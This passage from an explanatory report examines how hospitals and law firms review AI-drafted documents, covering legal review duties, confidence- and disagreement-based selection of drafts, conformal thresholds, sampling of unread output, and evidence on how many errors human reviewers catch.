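An organisation may have to review its drafts regardless of its own figures. The table covers a US federal regulation against discrimination in healthcare (45 CFR 92.201), two California laws (AB 3030 and SB 1120), a Texas law (SB 1188), the European Union's AI Act, and Formal Opinion 512 of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main US lawyers' organisation.

| Rule | What triggers review | Who must do it | Can good performance end the duty? |
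|---|---|---|---|
| 45 CFR 92.201 | Machine translation of a health text that affects someone's rights or access, needs to be accurate, or contains complex or technical language | A qualified human translator | No |
| AB 3030 | No duty to review, but unreviewed AI messages about a patient's health need a disclaimer | A licensed or certified healthcare provider, to avoid the disclaimer | No, the disclaimer applies however accurate the tool is |
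| SB 1120 | A health insurer uses software in deciding whether care is medically necessary | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | No |
| SB 1188 | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including recommendations on treatment | The practitioner | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system counts as high-risk | People with the necessary competence, training and authority | No, but the duty is to oversee the system, which need not mean reading every output |
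| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | A lawyer uses generative AI in legal work | The lawyer | It can reduce checking for some tasks, but not for court filings |

#### Translation in US healthcare

The translation rule binds health programmes that receive federal money, which includes most American hospitals. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out three conditions, any one of which is enough to require human review. A discharge letter will usually meet all three, so a hospital that translates its letters by machine needs a qualified translator to review each one, even if the software has a good record.

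HHS, the US health department, says the language-access duties have been in effect since July 2024. A federal court has since struck down parts of the wider 2024 rule, but International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes those parts as extending sex discrimination to cover gender identity. The government's online edition of the regulations still included the requirement for a human translator on 20 July 2026.

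Under the regulations, a qualified translator must be proficient in both languages, including any specialist vocabulary, and follow professional ethics, so a bilingual receptionist may not qualify. A clinician still needs to correct the English draft before the translator checks the Spanish against it. If the draft has wrongly dropped the word "possible", the translator will approve a Spanish version that repeats the mistake.

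#### California and Texas

California's AB 3030 lets a hospital choose between review and disclosure. The California Legislature (2024) required an AI-generated message to tell the patient that AI generated it and how to reach a person, unless a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" it. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed this duty as current law in August 2026.

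If the hypothetical hospital were in California and clinicians read all 1,000 letters, none would need the disclaimer. If they read a random 100, the other 900 would need it. The disclaimer may prompt some patients to question a mistake, but it won't help those who don't know that anything is missing.

The law sets no standard for how carefully the provider must read. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) says that the provider must also document the review and any changes. The Act's exemption does not require this, although a hospital would be wise to keep those records anyway. A physician who breaks the law may have to answer to the state medical board.

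SB 1120 is stricter but narrower. Since 1 January 2025, it has prohibited health insurers and their contractors from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history. The insurer must also review the software's performance periodically, but evidence that the software works well does not remove the need for a human decision.

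Texas's SB 1188, in force since 1 September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review all the records created with it, to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also tell their patients that they use it. The wording doesn't make clear whether these requirements cover a discharge tool that only condenses existing notes. If the tool also suggests diagnoses or treatments, a Texas doctor would struggle to defend reviewing only one letter in ten.

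#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires a second reviewer only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, with some exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities.

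Organisations do not yet have to meet these duties, which were due to start in August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

It can be hard to tell whether a particular tool is high-risk. CIOMS expects that companies will need to assess their drug-safety systems case by case, with legal advice. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that help authorities examine asylum claims, but the Act makes an exception for some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment. The developer of a tool that summarizes asylum interviews might try to rely on that exception. A regulator should be slow to accept the argument, because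 a summary can strongly influence how a caseworker reads a claim.

#### Lawyers' duties

ABA Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, interprets the American Bar Association's model rules of conduct. It is advisory, and the states set the rules that bind lawyers. Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and law firm managers should set clear policies and make sure staff are trained.

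Lawyers must review AI output, including citations, and correct any errors before submitting a court filing. For some other work, the ABA accepts that earlier testing can reduce the checking needed. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller group of contracts and found them accurate.

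No other rule in the table lets test results replace a human reader in this way. The opinion does not specify how many contracts the lawyer should test or how many errors would be too many. A lawyer who tested 20 ordinary leases and found no mistakes would still know very little about how the tool handles a lease with an unusual exception.

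## Choosing which drafts a person reads

A hospital that has time to review only 200 of its 1,000 drafts, and no legal duty to review them all, can do better than choosing the 200 at random. It can use fixed rules to select drafts in which an error would do the most harm, and use the model's confidence or disagreement between models to select those most likely to contain an error.

### Fixed rules

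A hospital's escalation rule can cover vulnerable patients, such as children, as well as risky drugs. A law firm might have a lawyer read every summary of a contract that contains an exclusion clause. Staff can see exactly what such a rule covers, and it applies regardless of the model's confidence.

Rules that look for particular words miss indirect wording. A search for "warfarin" will not find "continue her usual blood thinner". Favro's *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute Re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* gives an example from a US patent lawsuit. One company had searched its emails for messages containing "neck", "fan" and a word beginning with "infring". It later searched the emails that search had missed for "neck", "fan" and either of two people's names, and found 28 more, all relevant.

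Programs that learn which cases to pass on can also miss what the text only implies. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) describes one that decides when a small medical model should hand a case to a larger model. The combined system misclassified 4 of 279 treatment outcomes. In one of those errors, the note only implied the outcome, and the program failed to hand the case to the larger model.

A hospital can avoid some of these gaps by applying its rules to the prescribing system, which lists every drug in a standard form. It should never apply them only to the draft, because if the draft omits a patient's warfarin, the search will miss it and nobody will read the letter, even though it needs review.

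### The model's confidence

Developers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the words it generates, by asking it to rate its own answer, or by asking it the same question many times and counting how often the answers match. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared these methods on 50 graduate-level science questions and found none reliable enough to use alone.

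In Ding's larger test, which asked each question repeatedly, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three-quarters of the science questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. In a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7, the figure was 36%. These were hard multiple-choice questions, so the error rates don't carry over to discharge letters. But a model that always takes "history of heart failure" to mean that the condition has resolved will also give consistent answers, and a hospital that uses confidence to choose which drafts to review will send out that error unreviewed. Medical training does not reliably prevent this, since Keng and Sun's specialist model was more confident in its mistakes than the general one.

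A hospital could instead ask the model whether the notes contain enough evidence for a firm diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on this. The best scored 0.057 out of 1 at recognising insufficient evidence. After training on notes labelled against diagnostic criteria, the models scored between 0.59 and 0.66. Models can therefore learn this skill, but a buyer should not assume that a model has it.

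### Disagreement between models

A second model can catch some errors that the first makes confidently. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested 15 pairs of models on a general knowledge exam. In 12 of them, a measure of disagreement between the two models identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did.

This works only if the second model doesn't make the same mistake. When GPT-4.1 and one of three Claude models both got a question wrong in Ding's study, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. The study had at most 15 such questions per pair, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports about 60% across a much larger collection of tests. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, so the problem may grow as models improve. Wu and Xiao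 found a similar overlap when definitions were missing. It therefore makes sense to have a person read drafts on which the models disagree, but not to release a draft just because they agree.

### Setting a threshold

Once each draft has a confidence score, the hospital chooses a threshold and releases every draft above it unread. *Coverage* is the share of all drafts released this way. The other number to watch is the error rate among them:

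error rate = wrong drafts released unread / all drafts released unread

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores track accuracy, also lowers the error rate. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports this trade-off for 1,218 test answers.

| Coverage | Answers released | Wrong answers released | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
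| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

The least confident fifth of the answers contained 64 of the 89 errors. The last row shows no errors in 427 answers, but the true error rate for such answers could still be as high as about 0.7%.

Requiring a very low error rate can leave most cases to people. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), a system that recommended epilepsy drugs was right 97% to 99% of the time when its confidence was at least 0.95, but only 14% to 18% of cases reached that confidence.

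Passing on more cases improves accuracy only if the recipient does better on those cases. The small model in the evidence study was right 92.7% of the time by itself. Combined accuracy rose to 93.4% when the tenth of cases it was least confident about went to a larger model that was less accurate overall, but fell to 87.7% when half of the cases did.

#### What selection saves and costs

Suppose that, of the invented hospital's 1,000 drafts, the 200 with the lowest confidence scores contain 30 of the 50 misreadings. Reviewers still catch one misreading in three and take six minutes a draft. The table compares reading these 200 drafts with reading every draft, reading a random selection, and using the weaker confidence scores from earlier, whose lowest-scoring 200 drafts contained only 20 misreadings.

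| Drafts read | Misreadings in them | Corrected | Left in all 1,000 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 50 | about 17 | about 33 | 100 |
| Least confident 200, good scores | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Least confident 200, weak scores | 20 | about 7 | about 43 | 20 |
| Random 200 | 10 | about 3 | about 47 | 20 |

With good scores, the hospital saves 80 hours a month and leaves about seven more misreadings in its letters. If serious errors are spread across the drafts in the same way as other errors, about 48 a year reach a patient or family doctor instead of 40. The hospital could use some of the saved time to check the selected drafts more carefully. Reviewers would have to catch about 17 of the 30 misreadings in those drafts, instead of 10, to match the result of reading everything.

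The 800 unread drafts have an error rate of 2.5%. The 200 that a clinician has read and approved still contain 20 misreadings, a rate of 10%. So a family doctor would be wrong to trust a letter more because a clinician had checked it.

#### Likelihood and severity

Ranking drafts only by their chance of being wrong gives a misspelt street name the same priority as an equally likely wrong dose. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose multiplying the chance of an error by its severity and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then dividing by the effort the review takes. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, with time to review only 144.

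Ranking by likelihood alone left 88% of the errors uncorrected, and the new ranking left 72%. With either ranking, the 144 reviews covered almost as many wrong answers as they could, but the wrong answers reviewed under the new ranking were easier to fix.

Despite that gain, the new ranking left unread every answer that distorted the scope of its source, because Park and colleagues had rated such errors very hard to fix. Under their ratings, an answer certain to have distorted the scope ranked no higher than one with an 18% chance of containing a wrong number. Weighted by severity, the errors left unread were worse than before. A hospital should give severity more weight than ease of correction, since a clinician who finds a doubtful exception or hedge can telephone the ward.

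### Misread reports and mistaken reports

Low confidence may indicate that the model has misread its source, but it gives little warning that the source itself is wrong. Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports*, tested both possibilities on heart scan reports from one institution, covering 5,225 coronary vessels in 1,045 patients. Llama 3.3 70B read each report and classified the narrowing of each vessel into one of six categories.

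The researchers looked for misreadings by comparing the model's category with one a radiologist had assigned from the same report. They looked for mistaken reports by checking whether the scan report agreed with a later invasive angiogram, a more reliable test, about whether there was a serious blockage. Each comparison was possible for only some of the vessels.

Their best measure of confidence was the gap in probability between the model's two most likely choices at the point where it was least confident. They tested how much adding this measure improved a prediction of errors based on the severity of the narrowing, the calcium in the arteries and which vessel was affected. The ranking score in the table is the chance that the prediction gives a randomly chosen error a higher risk than a randomly chosen correct case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

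| | Model misread the report | Report disagreed with the angiogram |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels compared | 1,077 | 1,641 |
| Errors or disagreements | 110 (10.2%) | 476 (29.0%) |
| Of these, model was confident | 41 | 268 |
| Ranking score without the confidence measure | 0.805 | 0.618 |
| Ranking score with it | 0.862 | 0.625 |

The confidence measure clearly helped find misreadings. The tiny gain in the last column could easily be due to chance (P = 0.245). Where both comparisons were possible, the report disagreed with the angiogram for 42 vessels, and the model had read the report correctly for 38 of them. If a doctor writes the wrong dose in the notes, a discharge tool may likewise copy it with complete confidence.

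Even for misreadings, confidence was a weak signal by itself, with a ranking score of 0.580. A reviewer who read the less certain half of the vessels would have seen 69 of the 110 errors (63%), compared with about 50% for a random half. That is much worse than the running example assumes. Confidence was useful only when combined with facts about the case, which suggests that a hospital should use it together with rules.

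Only one radiologist labelled each report, so some of the 110 errors may be differences of opinion. The measure also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies that host commercial models may not provide.

### What conformal methods guarantee

A hospital that picks a threshold because it worked on past drafts may have been lucky. *Conformal* methods choose the threshold in a way that allows for luck. Experts label a set of past drafts, and the hospital decides what share of all its drafts it will tolerate being both wrong and unread. For each possible threshold, it counts the labelled drafts that would have gone out unread with an error. If *n* is the number of labelled drafts and *k* is that count, it picks the threshold with the highest coverage for which

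(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the tolerated share

With 200 labelled drafts and a tolerance of 2%, *k* can be at most 3. The extra 1 is a margin for the small sample, and it means that strict targets require many labelled drafts. For a tolerance of 0.1%, the hospital would need at least 999, even if none of the drafts it would have released was wrong.

The guarantee is that, on average, no more than 2% of new drafts will be wrong and go out unread. It does not cover any particular letter or group of patients, so the rate could be 1% on most wards and 10% on a small one.

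It also depends on the labelled drafts being like a random sample from all drafts, including future ones. A new ward, a new note template or an update to the model can break that assumption. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) recommends watching for such shifts and recalculating the thresholds when they occur.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, applied conformal methods to medical summaries, including 500 discharge summaries. They wanted no more than 15% of summaries to go out with an unsupported statement that nobody had flagged. When they could only release or hold back whole discharge summaries, they had to hold back about 80% of them. When they could flag individual sentences, they met the same target by flagging 23% of the sentences, so a reviewer could check those and keep the rest of the draft.

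Omissions were much harder to detect. To keep the average share of missed omissions below 15%, the system had to show reviewers 66% of the sentences in the patient's record, which did little to reduce their reading. A conformal method can make a poor detector safe only by giving people more to read.

Bedi and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumption fails. They set the threshold on short discharge records and applied it to long ones, and 17.5% of summaries had an unflagged unsupported statement, above the 15% target. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels, most of which came from GPT-5. On 15 consultation notes, the average share of omissions missed was 21% according to one clinician's labels and under 7% according to another's.

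### Sampling the unread pile

Lawyers in US lawsuits have to find the relevant documents in collections too large to read in full. They use searches or software to choose what people read, and then check the rest with an *elusion test*. They draw a random sample of the unread documents, read it and calculate the share that is relevant. Multiplying that share by the number of unread documents gives an estimate of how many relevant ones they missed.

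In the patent case, the company read a sample of 2,397 documents and found two relevant ones, or 0.08%. Favro applied that rate to the full set of 662,502 and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

Favro doubted the test because the sample contained none of the 28 emails that the new search found, and ordered the company to review the results of a further search. The order was sensible, but the absence of those emails was weak evidence against the sample, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about nine times in ten. Sampling estimates how much is missing overall. Searching for a common cause, such as one ward's private abbreviation, is a better way to find a small group of errors that share it.

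*Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that samples of about 2,400 are common because they give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that a sample of this size may reveal a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

The invented hospital has 800 unread drafts containing 20 misreadings. If its two experts check a random 200, they will find five on average. That is a rate of 2.5%, which gives the correct estimate of 20 for all 800 drafts, but finding five would also be consistent with a total anywhere from about 8 to 42. If the 800 drafts contain two serious errors, more often than not the sample will include neither.

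#### Errors in the pile people did read

An elusion test checks a sample of the unread documents, so it can't detect mistakes in the documents that people have already read. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an executive at a document-review firm, cites a 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave. Reviewers using older software appeared to have found 100% of the relevant documents, because the elusion sample contained none. When an expert checked a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions, the estimate was 64%. The reviewers had read many of the missing documents and marked them as irrelevant. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in the same 45,004-document collection.

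The hospital would make the same mistake if it tested only the unread drafts and assumed that its clinicians had caught every misreading in the drafts they read. After selective review, 20 misreadings remain in the 800 unread drafts and another 20 in the 200 that clinicians read. The hospital would conclude that review had removed 10 of 30 misreadings, when it had removed 10 of 50. The experts should therefore sample from both groups. If they check 150 unread drafts and 50 that a clinician has approved, they can expect to find about four misreadings in the unread drafts and five in the approved ones.

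## How many errors reviewers catch

When a person reads every draft, two numbers determine how many documents are still wrong afterwards:

residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)

For the invented hospital, the error rate after review is 5% × (1 − 1/3), or 3.3%, so 33 of the 50 misreadings each month remain after a full review. Raising the catch rate by ten percentage points would correct five more letters a month. A vendor can offer evidence about the draft error rate, but the catch rate depends on the hospital's own staff, software and schedules, so the hospital has to measure it.

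### Planted errors in messages to patients

The one-in-three figure is close to what Biro and colleagues found in 2025, when they planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describe the study. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts and edited them as they saw fit before "sending" them.

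Four of the drafts contained an error. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, as a stomach bug.

On average, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two-thirds of the four wrong drafts, and one physician corrected all four. At least 13 missed each error, and only five addressed the ketoacidosis. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

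For each draft containing an error, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent it unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without fixing the error. A hospital that counts edited drafts as corrected drafts would overestimate its catch rate. Asking the reviewers would not help much in estimating that rate either, because 90% of these physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

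The average is based on only 80 chances to catch an error, since 20 physicians each saw four. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful. On the other hand, 22% of the drafts were wrong, compared with 5% at the invented hospital, and errors may be easier to notice when they are frequent.

### Catch rates in other tests

Reviewers have done better elsewhere. The table applies each published rate to the hospital's 50 monthly misreadings. The oncologist rate comes from the study of planted errors in synthetic cancer records. The omission rate comes from Bedi and colleagues, whose clinicians had the source beside the summary. Fox and colleagues cite the radiologist rate, which is for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone.

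| Reviewers and task | Errors caught | Misreadings left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians, replies to patients | about 33% | about 33 |
| Oncology specialists, complex discharge summaries | 48% | 26 |
| Clinicians, omissions from medical summaries | 50% | 25 |
| Radiologists, missing words in reports | 62% | 19 |

The 12 radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the errors, so the same hospital could be left with 29 misreadings or four, depending on which radiologist does the reading.

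Clinicians did better still at catching errors in automated readings of electrocardiograms. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which they accepted a false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, which implies that they rejected it in about three-quarters. An electrocardiogram is a short tracing of the heart's electrical activity that doctors learn to read for themselves, whereas a discharge summary may condense hundreds of sentences.

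People looking for errors probably also find more than people trying to get a message out. A doctor with patients waiting to go home is in much the same position as the physicians in Biro's study, so it is still sensible to assume that reviewers catch one in three errors until the hospital has its own figure.

### What clinicians do with drafts in practice

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies from Stanford Health Care. They used a language model to check the drafts for errors and compared the drafts that clinicians had used with those they had not.

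| | Drafts | Errors flagged | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Not used | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |
| All | 1,570 | 1,025 | 0.65 |

The model counted errors in the drafts before anyone edited them, so the lower rate shows only that clinicians tended to choose better drafts, not that they removed about 60% of the errors. To calculate a catch rate, the researchers would have needed to know how many of the 36 errors the clinicians corrected before sending.

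Leaving a draft unused also doesn't count as catching its errors. The unused drafts contained 96% of the errors, but they also made up 92% of all drafts, so clinicians who ignored drafts at random would have avoided nearly as many errors. Clinicians may never have read some of the unused drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafts, and the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

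The error counts are also rough. When a physician checked 100 of the Stanford drafts, the model's detailed labels matched the physician's for only half of them.

Clinicians seem to have been better at avoiding obvious errors than subtle ones. The drafts they used were less likely to have the wrong name in the greeting or include another patient's data, but slightly more likely to miss a need for urgent care or leave out advice on when to seek help. These increases were about one percentage point or less and could be due to chance, since the used drafts contained only 36 errors. The pattern is still what one would expect if clinicians reject drafts that look wrong.

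A hospital can't rely on this kind of selection for discharge summaries, because every patient needs one. Doctors who reject a draft have to write the summary themselves, which gives them a strong reason to accept a draft that looks good enough.

#### Nine eye surgeons

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors decide when an answer is good enough. Nine ophthalmologists in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing a GPT-4o draft, and telling the model what to change. Three different doctors answered each question, each using a different method.

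When the doctors could edit the draft directly, they changed only 34 of the 144 answers (23.6%). Some of the changes were important, such as when one doctor corrected a draft that assured patients that no needle goes into the eye. Another doctor would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the draft's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong".

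The 23.6% is an editing rate. Nobody had counted the errors in the drafts beforehand, and many edits only shortened the text, so the study can't show what share of errors the doctors caught.

When editing drafts directly, doctors spent an average of 28 seconds per answer overall and 50 seconds on each one they changed. They therefore spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left alone, enough to read it once. Writing an answer from scratch took 52 seconds, so changing a draft saved almost no time and leaving it alone saved about half a minute.

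Even when reviewers catch few errors, a tool does not necessarily make documents worse, and these patients might have been better off with the drafts. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been written, rated 14 of the answers written from scratch as potentially harmful, compared with 7 of the edited drafts. The answers written from scratch were much shorter and often incomplete.

### How wrong advice changes clinicians' decisions

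Automation bias is the best-documented reason that reviewers miss errors. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the clearest estimate of its effect comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

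When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, even though they could see the images throughout. Experience helped, but the very experienced radiologists still gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases.

Randomised trials have found the same effect with other kinds of AI advice:

- Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians systematically biased recommendations on written cases. Their diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect, as Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Consilium*.
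- A trial listed in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) tested physicians who had received training in AI literacy. Flawed suggestions from a language model still made them less accurate, according to Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.
- *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents at two levels of radiology training on written breast-imaging cases. More training appeared to protect them strongly against the bias, but there were only about 20 residents.

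Other experiments had similar results. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software's suggested diagnosis was correct and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

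*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign of copying. A chatbot assisted some of the consultations, and researchers who tried to identify these from the doctors' notes did little better than guessing. But these doctors saw the patients and wrote the notes themselves. Copying may be much less of a risk when the doctor still has to produce the text.

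Most of these studies are about choosing a diagnosis, which is different from checking a letter against a record. A discharging doctor usually knows the patient, which should help in catching errors. However, the radiologists had to answer a question about every image, while a doctor who receives a finished letter can approve it without forming a view on most of its statements.

### Other reasons reviewers miss errors

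Rare errors are probably harder to notice. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' attention may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine, but they did not vary the number of errors to test this. At the invented hospital, a doctor who signs 20 letters a month would meet one misreading a month and one serious error every ten months. If the doctor caught one in three, they would find a serious error about once every two and a half years, so they would rarely see evidence that checking is necessary.

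A more accurate tool could therefore make its reviewers less careful, but it would still be worth having. If the draft error rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, fewer letters would be wrong than now even if reviewers caught no errors. But the hospital would then be paying for 100 hours of useless review a month.

The evidence that fluent text makes people less careful is weaker. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence is a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, cited by Bokov and colleagues. In it, explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

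Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that omissions are hard to detect because a reviewer has to know what the source contains. Yet the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so people do not seem to have the particular difficulty with omissions that Fox and colleagues found in model judges. The patient's message was short, though, and a doctor could recognise the missing warning from medical knowledge alone. That knowledge would not be enough to notice a missing detail about a particular patient, such as a scan due in March.

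Time pressure makes this worse, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Biro and colleagues list workload and burnout as possible explanations. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. On a busy ward with a long record to check, approving the draft is the quickest way to finish.

### What might raise the catch rate

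Marking likely errors for reviewers has the most direct experimental support. Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians carry out 75 reviews, and randomly assigned the documents to be reviewed with or without software flags for unsupported statements and likely omissions. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without the flags and 60.3% with them, and the reviews with flags took no longer.

The headline result of 79.0% is higher, but it appears to include omissions that the software marked but the clinician missed. An omission can be corrected only if someone notices it, so the gain of about ten percentage points is safer to use for planning. At the invented hospital, where reviewers catch one in three misreadings, the same gain on all misreadings would reduce the number missed from 33 to 28 a month. The result is preliminary because only three clinicians took part. It also does not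 show whether reviewers would stop looking for errors the software had not marked.

#### Links to the source

Links to sources make checking quicker, but they can also make a wrong statement more convincing. Chanda and colleagues had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

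The most useful cases for judging review are the 48 in which the physician was right and the system was wrong.

| Physician's view of the citations | Cases | Kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None supported the system's answer | 25 | 23 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The numbers are small, and nobody randomised the citations. Physicians who already found an answer persuasive may have judged the cited passage more generously, and no group saw answers without citations. The result is still a reason for caution, because a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the claim, as Chanda and colleagues point out. They also cite research in which even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust.

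Those links led to textbooks and guidelines. When a discharge summary links to the patient's own notes, the reviewer has an easier task, which is to check whether the notes contain the statement. The link should show enough surrounding text for the reviewer to see that "tumour" follows "cannot exclude". That would probably help reviewers catch distorted statements, but a trial would need to show that they open the links.

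#### Shorter drafts

The ophthalmologists found long drafts hard to check. One described "a maze of information" and said it was not trivial to read eight lines and decide what to add or delete. When the ophthalmologists changed drafts, they deleted material more often than they added or corrected it. A shorter draft has fewer statements to verify, but Sharma and colleagues did not test whether shortening drafts helps doctors catch more errors. Shortening can also remove the hedges and exceptions that review is meant to protect, so a hospital should cut repetition and standard phrases first.

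Better drafts may save more effort than shorter ones. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that adapting drafts to each physician's communication style improved their accuracy by 33% and reduced editing by 26%. This does not show that physicians catch more of the remaining errors, and they might find drafts in their own style harder to question.

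#### Forced comparison

The hospital could make reviewers compare the most dangerous items with the source before they can sign. Suppose half of the five serious errors each month involve medicines, and the comparison raises the share of those that reviewers catch from one in three to four in five. Reviewers would then miss about 2.2 serious errors a month instead of 3.3.

The 80% is an assumption, and the available evidence gives reason for caution. A 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and colleagues, listed in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, found that "cognitive forcing" strategies, which prompt doctors to reconsider their first judgement, did not reduce bias in diagnosis. Physicians in Chanda's study had to rate every source before giving a final answer, but still abandoned a right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one.

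Reviewers asked to tick a box beside the dose would probably be doing it out of habit within a week. It would be better if they entered the dose from the prescribing system without seeing the draft, and the software compared their entry with the draft. Reviewers would then only have to copy the dose, not judge whether the draft looks right, although this method needs a trial too. Where the prescribing system can supply the dose directly, the software should compare it with the draft and leave the reviewer to deal with mismatches.

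#### Planted errors as a continuous test

The hospital can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch the way Biro and colleagues did, by adding known errors to a few real drafts. The software must keep each altered draft out of the record and restore the correct text before release, whether or not the reviewer notices the error. Staff should know about the test, but not which drafts it affects.

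If the hospital planted 20 errors a month, it would have 60 after three months. If doctors caught 20 of those, the catch rate would be 33%, with a plausible range of about 23% to 46%. That range is narrow enough to show that review is weak, but too wide to detect a small decline. With 50 doctors, each would have seen only one or two planted errors, so managers should not use the results to rank individuals.

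The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones, including dropped expressions of uncertainty and missing follow-up plans, because the share of misspelt drug names that reviewers catch would be a poor guide to how many omissions they catch. Planting errors may also make reviewers more alert, because they see mistakes more often and can learn afterwards what they missed. But Biro's study supports using planted errors only to measure how many errors reviewers catch, so the hospital should not count on them to improve review.

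### Whether sign-off mainly moves the blame

If reviewers miss two errors in three, a signature is weak evidence that a letter is correct, though it does establish who is responsible. Sharma and colleagues note that licensed practitioners, not AI systems, are accountable for medical advice. Sign-off therefore arguably protects mainly the hospital and the vendor. They benefit from the time saved, while the doctor who had six minutes to check the letter is responsible for its errors.

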